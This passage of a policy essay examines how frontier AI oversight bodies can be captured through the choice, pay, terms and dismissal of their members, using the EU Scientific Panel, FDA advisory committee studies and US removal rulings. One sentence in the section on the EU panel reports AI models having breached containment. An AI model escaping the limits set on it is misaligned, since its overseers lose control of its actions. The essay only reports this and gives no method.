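# Choosing and rotating the members of AI oversight bodies so that they resist capture

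## How an oversight body can be captured through its members

An oversight body for frontier AI is a panel, agency, board or inspectorate that examines, advises on or restrains the handful of companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its overseers, the people who sit on it or work for it, have to understand systems that few people outside those companies know well. They also have to stay independent of the companies and of the politicians who gave them the job. Capture is a lasting failure of that independence, in which the body's decisions shift away from the public interest and towards a party it should check or be independent of. Some routes to capture, such as advertising campaigns, don't involve the choice of members, but capture can also happen through the members, depending on who picks them, who pays them, how long they serve and what job they take next.

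### What oversight bodies do, and what capturing one is worth

Some bodies, such as the EU's Scientific Panel of independent experts, only advise. Others, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, test models. The EU's AI Office can also investigate, because the AI Act puts legal duties on the developers of the largest models, including adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents.

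Licensing is newer, and American states have moved first. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of laws on private auditors who are licensed or otherwise officially recognised to check AI developers' safety practices. In September 2026 California passed a framework under which a state agency designates such auditors, though no developer has to hire one. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit for catastrophic risk, starting in 2028. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months by auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. Under a licensing scheme, both the auditors and the officials who decide who may be an auditor are overseers. A company that captured those officials would have little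 need to capture individual auditors.

The more power a body has, the more it is worth capturing. A friendly member of a licensing board can save a company months of delay or impose them on a rival, whereas a friendly member of an advisory panel can only soften a recommendation that a minister may ignore anyway. Governments also have reasons to capture a powerful body. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a government clearinghouse for reports of AI dangers, but warns that the state could use safety reporting as cover for surveillance, demand backdoors, or punish companies that have fallen out of political favour. Safeguards on members should therefore increase with the body's powers. Someone who can stop a product launch should at least be banned from holding shares, though such a ban may be excessive for an occasional adviser.

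### The forms of capture, and how to recognise it

Material capture works through money, jobs, funding or threats. Informational capture happens when overseers depend on the companies they oversee for facts, expertise and eventually their way of seeing the problem. Political capture is capture by the government or party that appoints, funds or can dismiss them. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, Moritz von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, separately describes "cultural" capture, in which overseers see industry people as their own kind, defer to their status or feel loyal to them. Here it counts as informational because it changes what overseers notice and believe without any payment.

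In the classic theory of capture, set out in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, obtains its own regulation, and that the regulation mainly serves the industry. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. An industry that stands to gain a great deal from a rule will offer politicians votes and campaign resources in return for it. Each voter loses only a little, too little to justify the effort of learning about the rule. A politician who refuses the industry therefore makes a determined enemy and earns little thanks from voters. Industries use this influence to seek, among other things, control over the entry of rivals. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a single new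 trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

Economists kept denouncing the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads, for favouring them. Stigler remarked in closing that it was useless to preach to the commissioners or to the people who appointed them. To get a different commission, he thought, reformers would have to change its political support and reward commissioners for something other than their services to the railroads. If he was right, appointing more upright people achieves little while the rewards stay the same.

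Stigler inferred the purpose of a regulation from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this method finds capture far too easily, because every regulation benefits someone. They also discuss an 1892 letter, for example, in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to favour the railroads more as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of early capture, but Carpenter and Moss answer that it records only the prediction of one lawyer with a stake in the matter.

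They set a stricter test with three parts. Suppose a government testing institute drops a whole class of safety tests after talks with developers. Anyone who calls this capture must first offer an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could prove wrong. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests the purposes written into statutes as one possible yardstick. The accuser must then show that dropping the tests moved policy away from that interest and towards the developers', which it would not have done if the tests were worthless. Finally, the accuser must show that the developers deliberately pursued the change and were effective enough to explain an appreciable part of it, not just that they had a motive or benefited.

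Carpenter and Moss admit that such a high bar may miss real cases, but they consider false alarms the more common mistake. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public still benefits from regulation, but less than it should. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a wholly new agency. Capture can produce extra rules that shut out competitors, but in what they call corrosive capture, companies instead get rules weakened or left unenforced.

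Their test is for judging whether capture has already happened. People designing an oversight body can close off a route to capture without proving that anyone has used it, though they should weigh the drawbacks of doing so.

### What experts on AI policy reported

The most direct evidence about AI comes from 17 interviews that Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They spoke with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them American. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI at the time. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews. It covers steering the conversation towards some risks and away from others, and supplying the default standards and measurements that officials then adopt. Lobbying and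 other direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academia in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in 9. Only four experts named donations and gifts as currently important, and none named private threats.

Most of these channels lead to informational capture, which is unsurprising in a field where companies know far more than officials. Some experts did not yet see the revolving door, the movement of people between government and industry, as a major problem, but others expected it to become one once there were rules to enforce.

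The numbers show how often experts mentioned each channel while looking at a prepared list. They do not measure how much any channel influenced a decision. The researchers did not sample at random or approach anyone then working at a company that develops general-purpose models. Most interviewees did not think US policy was already captured. For the choice of overseers, the most important limitation is the timing of the interviews. No government in the United States, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so there were few oversight positions worth trying to influence, and no interviewee described companies trying to achieve capture through the structure of oversight institutions.

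### Why AI is a hard case

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make capture more likely: fast innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulators, and concentrated resources. Frontier AI meets all three. Because there are only a few developers, an overseer who wants to stay in the field has few possible employers, and may have already worked for one of them. Von Knebel writes that nearly all the relevant expertise is inside the companies and that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private employers pay more. An expert in the study by Wei and colleagues compared the situation to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible authorities were both free of industry ties and unlikely to want an industry job later.

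Frontier AI companies pay staff partly in shares, which employees can keep after they leave. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many frontier AI experts hold equity in these companies. It recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit, while everyone else on the audit need only disclose theirs. A total ban would be simpler but might make the audit team hard to staff.

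Secrecy adds to the dependence. According to Kalkar and colleagues, frontier companies largely decide what outsiders assess, who runs the tests, who pays and which results become public. Evaluators have complained that companies withhold model details and set very short deadlines. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their laboratories with employee-like privileges, and disputes soon followed over what the evaluators may publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that both sides agree on access rights before a review begins, so that a developer cannot narrow them once the evaluators find something worrying.

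Appointing able and honest members does not solve this, because they can still lack control of the computing power, funding and model access they need. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. In one exercise, the Kenyan institute built test tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record of it running a model itself. Across the African projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding and model access never had more than partial independence. Even access may not be enough. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that disclosure restores oversight where the obstacle is a trade secret, but stops doing so once a system's capabilities exceed those of the people judging it.

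### One seat from beginning to end

A nine-member board that licenses frontier models might reserve one seat for an expert in testing them for dangerous capabilities. A company or government can influence that seat at six points.

Capture starts with the candidate pool, the set of people from whom the appointer chooses. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies fund university laboratories, endow professorships and invite sympathetic researchers onto advisory boards. The companies find people who already agree with them and make them prominent, so nobody has to change an opinion for money. When the oversight body advertises a seat, these people have the best credentials. A government can shape the pool more simply, by writing a job description that only its own officials fit.

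When the final choice is made, a company can lobby the appointer, and a ruling party can prefer a loyalist. The balance of the whole body matters as well as the merit of each member. Von Knebel cites the EU's earlier High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had four ethicists among its 52 members. The group dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens, and critics blamed industry's influence in the group. Their explanation is plausible, but the head count alone would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

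After an expert is appointed, capture can happen through the way work is assigned. A developer with a say in who examines its models can ask for the examiner who gave it the least trouble last time. Companies that hire outside evaluators today choose the evaluators themselves. Even if the developer makes no request, an expert who examines it for years may become more lenient through familiarity.

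Money is the fourth route to capture. An expert member probably earns less than the staff of the company they oversee, and may still own shares in it. Companies can also help pay the expert's salary. Wei and colleagues heard that companies help fund congressional posts for technically trained staff that public budgets do not cover.

Later the expert begins to think about renewal and who decides it. Where a minister can reappoint or dismiss members, political capture can happen without an explicit threat. Access to the next model matters to an outside evaluator in the same way that reappointment matters to a member. Adan and colleagues point to research on scientists who depend on industry infrastructure and feel pressure to avoid findings that might lead to them losing access later.

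Finally, members may be influenced by the prospect of a later job at a company they oversee. One expert told Wei and colleagues that how a single line of law is read could leave a company "above water or underwater", and expected the revolving door to speed up as a result. The evidence is mixed on whether the hope of a company job makes overseers more lenient.

A measure that blocks one route to capture can leave another open or make it worse. A single non-renewable term frees an expert from worrying about reappointment, but it also means that he or she will soon be looking for work. Making the final choice by lottery stops the minister from picking the member, but it doesn't change a candidate pool that company grants have already shaped.

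### Competence against independence

Nearly every safeguard at these six points reduces the number of candidates. In a hypothetical country, 200 people can judge whether a developer's safety tests are sound. A rule against company employees and shareholders excludes 140 of them, and a rule against company research grants excludes another 30. Half of the remaining 30 refuse the job because they could not work for a developer for two years afterwards. That leaves 15 people to fill nine seats and every technical staff position.

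Rules that prevent material capture can allow informational capture if they leave a board with less expert members, because a board that cannot check a developer's claims has to take the developer's word. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing at which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials to testify. The officials mixed real help with points that suited the company, and only a knowledgeable listener could tell the two apart.

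From outside, it is hard to tell whether technical experts have been captured. Another interviewee remarked that congressional offices with more technical staff are less likely to adopt the most extreme regulation. Those staff may be showing good judgement, or they may have absorbed the industry's outlook along with its training.

Von Knebel concludes that regulators should build up their own expertise while drawing on industry's under safeguards. That seems right, and it makes adequate funding part of the defence against capture, because understaffed regulators rely most on the companies. But it doesn't settle which way of choosing members best combines competence and independence. No trial has compared appointment methods for the same AI body, for example by filling some seats on a licensing board by lot and others by ministerial choice, then checking which members decided better. Carpenter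 and Moss note that such experiments are usually impossible in the study of regulation. In AI, people would also disagree about how to judge the results, since the experts in the 17 interviews named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Most of the evidence on each method therefore comes from other fields, such as banking, patents and medicine, where experts are easier to find outside the firms under review.

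## Expert panels chosen by open call

In an open call, the appointer publishes the qualifications for a seat, anyone who meets them may apply, and the appointer picks from the applicants. The EU chose its Scientific Panel this way. The panel's sixty experts advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. An open call makes it harder for a company or a minister to control the candidate pool, because people can apply without a patron. But the appointer still makes the final choice, and many of the best applicants have had grants or jobs from AI companies.

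### How the Commission picked sixty experts

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the panel at sixty members and requires the Commission to select them for up-to-date expertise, independence from AI providers (the Act's word for developers), impartiality and diligence. Each country in the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have at least one national on the panel and no more than three. Nationals of these thirty countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats. The Commission must prefer the candidate from the under-represented gender when two candidates are equally qualified.

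Kai Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament and worked on the AI Act negotiations, wrote in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that national governments had to approve the regulation and used that power to press for the quotas. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have someone ready to judge the most advanced models. He urged the Commission to use an exception in the regulation that lets it leave a country out if no qualified national applies or if the panel would otherwise lack important expertise.

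The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) was open for applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025. It required applicants to have a doctorate in a relevant area or equivalent experience, a record of scientific impact, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, which ranged from testing what models can do to measuring the computing power used to train them. Applicants sent a CV, a statement of up to two pages and a declaration of interests. They could add a statement from a public authority vouching for their expertise, which gave governments an accepted way to support the candidates they preferred. Zenner warned the Commission not to trust such recommendations blindly.

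Hundreds of people applied, and the European Commission announced the sixty it had chosen on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Qualified applicants who were not chosen go on a reserve list, from which the Commission can replace members who leave early.

The regulation does not require the Commission to publish who applied, how it ranked them or why it turned anyone down. Outsiders can check whether the sixty members are qualified, but not whether the Commission passed over somebody better or more likely to criticise it. Drawing lots among the qualified applicants would remove the Commission's discretion to choose between them, but would also make it harder for the Commission to balance the panel.

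### Who got the seats

Of the 60 members on the European Commission's list, 49 are nationals of the thirty countries, one more than the minimum. Every EU country has a seat. Seven countries (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden) have the maximum of three, and Liechtenstein has none. The other eleven members include the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, two Americans and one Chinese national.

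The quotas are based on nationality, and many European researchers work abroad. ELLIS (2026), a network of European AI researchers, names ten affiliates on the panel and their employers. One of the Italians works at Oxford and one of the Spaniards at Cambridge. The quotas therefore reduced the panel's expertise less than Zenner feared, since the Commission could fill a small country's seat with a national working at a leading laboratory abroad.

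Most members work in academia, and the rest work in organisations linked to the public sector, in independent research or in civil society. One works for the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit (CAIS, 2026). The University of Cambridge reported that the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and two other members belong to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and that two more are former members of it. Five people out of sixty are too few to win a vote on their own, but people who have worked together may share assumptions about which dangers matter, and nationality quotas and conflict-of-interest rules do little to prevent this.

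Other members have a stake in the rules themselves. Matthias Samwald of MedUni Vienna co-led the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which leading developers now use. Few people can know the code better, but someone who helped write it may be slow to conclude that part of it doesn't work.

People who used to work for a developer can join the panel. Miles Brundage, one of the two Americans, worked at OpenAI until 2024. Only during their term does the regulation forbid members to be employed by an AI provider or to have a contract with one that could affect their independence. It is less clear about contracts held by a member's employer. This matters for people from external testing organisations such as Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI models before release and whose co-founder Marius Hobbhahn is on the panel. Zenner had argued that the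 panel needed such people, who have direct experience of finding risks in companies' models from the outside.

By comparison, the Commission's AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, a company with a large stake in AI. In June 2026, Transparency International EU and three other groups called on the Commission to revoke his appointment (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission to revoke AI*).

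### What the panel can do, and what the Commission controls

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert. This is a formal warning to the AI Office that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with "systemic risk", a class that carries extra duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert lets the Commission demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model or request changes to it.

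Under the final regulation, an alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 members. The draft had required a larger, qualified majority. The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) called this an unnecessarily high bar, since an alert triggers nothing automatically. The AI Office must process a complete alert within two weeks, but it may close the alert without acting. The institute also wanted the AI Office to publish a summary of each such decision, but the regulation does not require this.

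An alert needs the support of a majority of all members, not just of those who vote. Read literally, this means that a member who is absent or recused because of a conflict of interest has the same effect as one who votes against the alert. If 12 of the 60 members had to sit out a vote on one company's model, 31 of the remaining 48 would have to agree, or nearly two-thirds. A company with ties to many members would then be better protected from an alert, even if all those members had behaved properly. The panel can adopt more detailed voting procedures, and it would do well to decide how recusals count before it faces a contested case.

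The panel can also ask for a developer's documents. The member in charge of a task, known as the rapporteur, needs the backing of a third of the panel to make the request. The AI Office can refuse a request it considers unnecessary or disproportionate.

The European Commission controls most other matters. It appoints the chair and vice-chair on the members' recommendation. It also chooses the rapporteur and two contributors who do the work on each task, after consulting the chair. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre run the secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest. Rapporteurs and contributors receive pay only for tasks the AI Office requests. Members may prepare an alert on their own initiative, but without pay.

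The Commission also decides whether to renew members' two-year terms. It can do so any number of times, although the chair and vice-chair can hold those posts for only two terms. All sixty terms end together, so the Commission could replace the whole panel at once, which staggered terms would prevent. Article 68 of the AI Act forbids members to take instructions from anyone, but they may still consider how their work affects their chances of renewal.

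These arrangements leave the panel more exposed to political capture than to capture by a single company. The danger would be greatest if the Commission wanted to be lenient with developers, for instance during a trade dispute, while the panel wanted to warn of a risk. In the panel's first months, it and the Commission have worked together. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published in November 2026, members contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic after models breached containment. The AI Office asked the companies about every such breach, whether it had affected the EU, and what they had changed afterwards.

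### What members declare

A declaration of interests is a signed list of the ties that might bias a person, or might reasonably seem to. Candidates for the panel must list their jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and legal work in the field over the past five years, along with any role in running an organisation or advising it on science. They must also declare research support, including support in kind, that they or their institution received in that period. Shares count if they are worth more than €10,000 in one company or carry at least 5% of the votes. The form also covers patents, expert testimony and the interests of a spouse, parents and children. It ends with an open question about anything else that could seem to undermine the candidate's independence.

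Declaring an interest does not disqualify anyone. Officials at the European Commission read the answers, check public sources such as the candidate's publications and decide whether there is a conflict. If there is, they can exclude the candidate or appoint them with restrictions, such as recusal from certain meetings, drafting work or votes. The Commission publishes the declarations of the people it appoints but takes technical steps to keep them out of search results.

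The form is more thorough than many critics of such declarations assume, and it covers grants. But it has no column for amounts, so a small travel grant can look the same as a gift that pays for a whole laboratory. The question about research support also covers the candidate's institution, so nearly everyone at a large university may have to answer yes, and their answers would do little to show which candidates really depend on such support.

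Early access to unreleased models and free computing time do not appear by name on the form, though a researcher who relies on them might list them as support in kind. Researchers can also easily overlook indirect funding. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported close ties between the UN's AI panel and donors who had financed AI companies. A researcher with a foundation grant may never have asked where the foundation's donors invest.

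Candidates disclose friends, siblings and former colleagues on the form only if they think to mention them under the open question. Members must also report upcoming activities, which would include a job they have accepted but not one they hope to get. The regulation sets no waiting period before a former member may join a developer.

### Whether to eliminate conflicts or manage them

The AI Act requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent" conflicts of interest. Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told the Commission that managing them would be impossible. Their letter, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. They quote David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety regulator, who wrote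 that conflicts of interest must be eliminated because they cannot be managed.

They also argue that an AI company can challenge decisions in court if the panel that advised on them is not objectively impartial. They cite D&A Pharma, a drug company that won such a case at the EU's Court of Justice in March 2024. Even if an expert's advice is sound, the expert's ties to a rival could give the company under review grounds to challenge the decision. The more an enforcement action costs a developer, the more carefully its lawyers will read the experts' declarations of interests.

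Zenner, by contrast, thinks industry ties need not be a problem as long as a decent number of members have none and the panel is impartial as a group. He writes that the best people in AI often have some contact with industry through research grants, policy work or contracts to attack models in search of weaknesses.

The two sides disagree mainly about how many good experts are free of ties. ICCL expects the Commission to find enough of them easily, because public money already funds the best academics in Europe. But the same letter quotes an American competition official who said that truly neutral academic experts had become increasingly rare. If that is true of AI, a complete ban on ties would rule out a large share of the people who understand the models. Hundreds of people applied, but nobody outside the Commission knows how many were both qualified and free of ties.

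Zenner's argument also has a weakness. The whole panel of sixty votes on alerts, but a rapporteur and two contributors carry out each task, so balance across the panel is little help if those three all have the same tie.

### Evidence from American drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long asked committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs. The committees advise the agency, which makes the final decision, much as in the EU's arrangement. The agency recorded both the votes and the members' financial ties, so researchers could compare them.

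*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Peter Lurie and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 committees from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting participant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of committee members sat out because of one. Some kinds of conflict were weakly related to how people voted. Excluding the votes of conflicted participants made the margin less favourable to the drug in most cases, but it did not change the majority at any meeting studied. Lurie worked at the time for Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns against such conflicts, so he had no obvious reason to play the problem down.

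This kind of recount assumes that the remaining members would have voted the same way without their conflicted colleagues in the room. But a respected specialist who speaks early in a meeting may sway several others, and the recount would not capture that influence.

*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011, and separated ties to one company from ties to several. Members whose only financial ties were to the company behind the drug had odds of voting in its favour 1.49 times those of members without ties, which would raise an even chance to about 60%. For members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds were almost five times those of members without ties, which would raise an even chance to about 83%.

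Members with ties to both the company and its competitors had odds 1.16 times those of members without ties, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This may be because someone who works with several companies has little reason to favour any of them and can risk annoying one. But the estimate is also compatible with a moderate bias, so it does not prove that such members are unbiased.

There are other reasons for caution. Companies may recruit advisers who already like their drugs, in which case the opinion came before the money. The FDA also screened members before meetings, so neither study can show how people with the most serious conflicts would have voted. Both studies measured whether members favoured the company, not whether they were right, and some members with ties may have known the drug better than their colleagues.

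### Which ties should disqualify an AI expert

The American results support the EU's ban on current jobs and contracts with providers, and they suggest that people tied to a single developer need the closest scrutiny. The Commission can identify these people from their declarations, which name each source of support. It could, for example, refuse to assign a model's evaluation to a researcher whose only industry funding comes from that model's developer.

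The reassuring result about ties to several companies applies less well to the AI panel. A vote on a drug mostly affects one company, and its competitors may gain if the drug fails. An alert about one AI model is similar, but the panel also advises on how to test models and which ones to class as risky, where developers' interests often coincide. An expert with grants from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may have no favourite among them, yet all three might prefer easier tests. Recusal would not solve this, because a member with any tie to the industry would have to sit out most of the panel's general work.

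Excluding everyone with a tie to industry can make it hard to fill seats with qualified people. In 2007 Congress made the FDA cut back on the waivers that let experts with conflicts of interest serve on its committees. Congress dropped that limit in 2012, after complaints that the agency was struggling to find qualified members. The shortage would probably be worse in frontier AI, where so much of the expertise is inside the companies. According to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, the UK's AI institute hired people with more than 50 years of combined technical experience from frontier laboratories in under three months. None of them would have been eligible under a rule against past employment at those laboratories.

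ICCL suggested a way to keep some of this knowledge. It wrote that if the Commission ran short of experts without conflicts of interest, those with conflicts could join the Advisory Forum instead of the panel. The forum is a separate body that includes industry and has 174 members, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). Its members can explain how the models work without voting on alerts about them. The panel can also hold public hearings with outsiders, so it can question a company's engineers without giving them seats.

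The rules could also be stricter for some members than for others. One member among sixty has little effect on an alert, so a past job or a small grant seems tolerable there in exchange for expertise. A rapporteur can shape the evidence that everyone else sees, so ICCL's standard is better for that role. It is also practical, because each task needs only three people without ties to the developer concerned.

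## Political appointment, fixed terms and dismissal

Under political appointment, an elected government picks the overseers and can lose votes if they fail. The danger is political capture, which countries usually guard against by giving overseers fixed terms and limiting the grounds for dismissing them. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court removed most of that protection for American regulators. The US AI testing centre, which never had such protection, went through two directors between April and July that year.

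### How political appointment works

In the United States, the president nominates the most senior officials and the Senate decides whether to confirm them. For "inferior officers", who work under a senior official, Congress can let department heads make the appointment without a Senate vote. On most multi-member commissions, the president's party gets only a bare majority of the seats. Members serve fixed terms, and for decades the law let the president remove them only "for cause", which does not include a disagreement over policy. Cause usually means "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

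Senate confirmation lets a second institution veto an appointment, but not a dismissal. The Senate confirmed Susan Monarez as head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in July 2025. The White House fired her after less than a month in the job, saying that she wasn't "aligned with" the president's agenda (Michigan Public, 2025). Her lawyers said she had been punished for standing up for science.

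The main argument for political appointment is that elected officials are accountable for the choice. Overseeing AI involves questions that expertise alone cannot settle, such as how long to delay a useful model for a small reduction in risk, and an elected government has a better claim to decide them than a panel of experts. A government that can replace overseers can also remove a member whom industry has captured, rather than wait for a protected nine-year term to end.

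Stigler's argument applies most strongly to obscure posts. Very few people will change their vote over who runs a testing centre, but AI companies will notice the appointment and may lobby over it.

### The arithmetic of staggered terms

Staggered terms end in different years, so that no single appointer fills every seat at once. If terms last T years and end at even intervals, 1/T of the seats come up each year, and an appointer in office for t years fills t/T of them in total. A president who serves four years therefore fills a majority of the seats (4/7) if terms last seven years, but a minority (4/9) if they last nine. To keep an appointer's share below half, terms must be more than twice as long as the appointer's time in office.

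| Board | Seats filled in 4 years | Seats filled in 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seats, 7-year terms | 4 | 7 |
| 9 seats, 9-year terms | 4 | 8 |
| 9 seats, 12-year terms | 3 | 6 |
| 7 seats, 14-year terms (the Federal Reserve Board) | 2 | 4 |

A president who wins a second term gets a majority on all four boards. Staggering terms delays control by one party but doesn't prevent it. The delay still has some value, as on the board with seven-year terms, where members chosen by earlier presidents hold the majority for most of the first term because the fourth vacancy comes up only in the president's fourth year.

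The table assumes that nobody leaves early. On the board with nine-year terms, five members have terms that outlast a four-year presidency. If one of them resigns, the president can fill a fifth seat and gain a majority. If each member had a 10% chance of leaving in any given year, the chance that at least one of the five would leave within four years is about 88%. Twelve-year terms are safer because two of the six remaining members would have to leave, but the chance of that is still about 67% at the same departure rate.

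Early departures from AI oversight bodies are likely because industry pays more, and longer terms give members more time to leave. A better remedy is to stop the current appointer from filling early vacancies freely, for example by requiring replacements to come from a reserve list that an earlier government drew up.

Fixed terms don't protect members if the appointer can dismiss them at will. A new president could replace all nine on the first day. That might not be necessary, since members who have seen a colleague dismissed may comply to keep their own seats.

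### Whether legal protection changes what regulators do

Governments that cannot dismiss regulators may take more care to appoint loyal ones. In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) studied about 700 top appointments to more than 100 regulatory agencies in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013. The more legal independence an agency had, the more likely its appointees were to have ties to a governing party. One explanation is that ministers who can't give an agency orders want to appoint people who will do what they want without being told. Another is that the most important agencies attract both stronger legal protection and more interest from party leaders.

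A party tie does not prove that a regulator serves the party. *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Wood and Waterman, 1991) examined conduct more directly by tracking the output of seven American agencies under Presidents Carter and Reagan. All seven changed their output in response to political pressure, and new appointments had more effect than budgets, legislation or congressional hearings. Voters may have wanted these changes, so the study shows that appointments give politicians control, but not that politicians used it against the public interest.

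Party balance rules also seem to have some effect. *Partisan Balance with Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018) used commissioners' political donations to compare their views, and found that in recent decades members from the other party have held different views from the president's. As the American parties moved apart, it became harder for presidents to satisfy the rules by appointing members of the other party who agreed with them. AI policy does not yet divide the parties as clearly, so a president could probably still find a member of the other party who shared his views on it.

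The best-known evidence on dismissal comes from central banks. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) compares legal independence with inflation in up to 72 countries. In industrial countries, banks with more legal independence had lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence had no clear relationship with inflation, but countries that replaced their central bank governors often had higher inflation. Causation may run both ways, since a government may dismiss a governor because inflation is high. Even so, the result suggests that designers of AI oversight bodies should consider how long members stay in office as well as their legal protections.

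Political appointment can also reduce competence. David Lewis (2007), in *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, compared federal programmes using the grades that the George W. Bush administration gave them. Programmes run by political appointees got lower grades for management than programmes run by career officials, who had more experience in their agencies and stayed longer. The appointees had more education and more varied careers, but neither was related to better grades. The pattern may not hold for frontier AI, because a career official with twenty years in a standards agency may have no experience with large language models.

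### The two Supreme Court rulings of June 2026

In March 2025 President Trump removed two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, his only stated reason was that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. This did not count as cause under the law, and one of the two, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

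The Supreme Court ruled for the president by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be able to remove at will the officials who use it on his behalf. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) because their work was partly legislative and partly judicial. The majority found that description untenable today, because the FTC issues binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in federal court.

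Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, called the decision "egregiously wrong" and pointed out that Congress had been creating independent agencies since the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887. Justice Gorsuch voted with the majority but doubted whether Congress would have given these agencies so much power if it had known the president would control them. Although the case concerned only the FTC, the Congressional Research Service expects that the president can now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will.

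On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, in August 2025 over alleged false statements on mortgage documents. She denied that he had the cause the law requires, and the Court voted five to four not to let him remove her while her lawsuit continues. Paul Weiss explains that, for the Federal Reserve, cause must imply unfitness for the post, so the president can't remove a governor just because he would prefer someone more agreeable. The Court also held that Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. It did not decide whether the allegations were true, and Trump may still be able to remove her by following the right procedure.

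The majority based the exception on history. The First and Second Banks of the United States operated independently of the president in the country's early decades, and the justices saw the Federal Reserve as their successor. Justice Sotomayor asked in *Slaughter* why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that only Congress could change the Federal Reserve's protection (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

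The practical case for an independent central bank also applies to AI. A president may be tempted to cut interest rates before an election even if that causes inflation later, and may be equally tempted to approve a risky model because it promises growth or an advantage over China. But unlike the Federal Reserve, an AI regulator has no predecessor from the 1790s, and under the Court's reasoning that probably matters more than the practical similarity.

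### What protection an American AI regulator could still have

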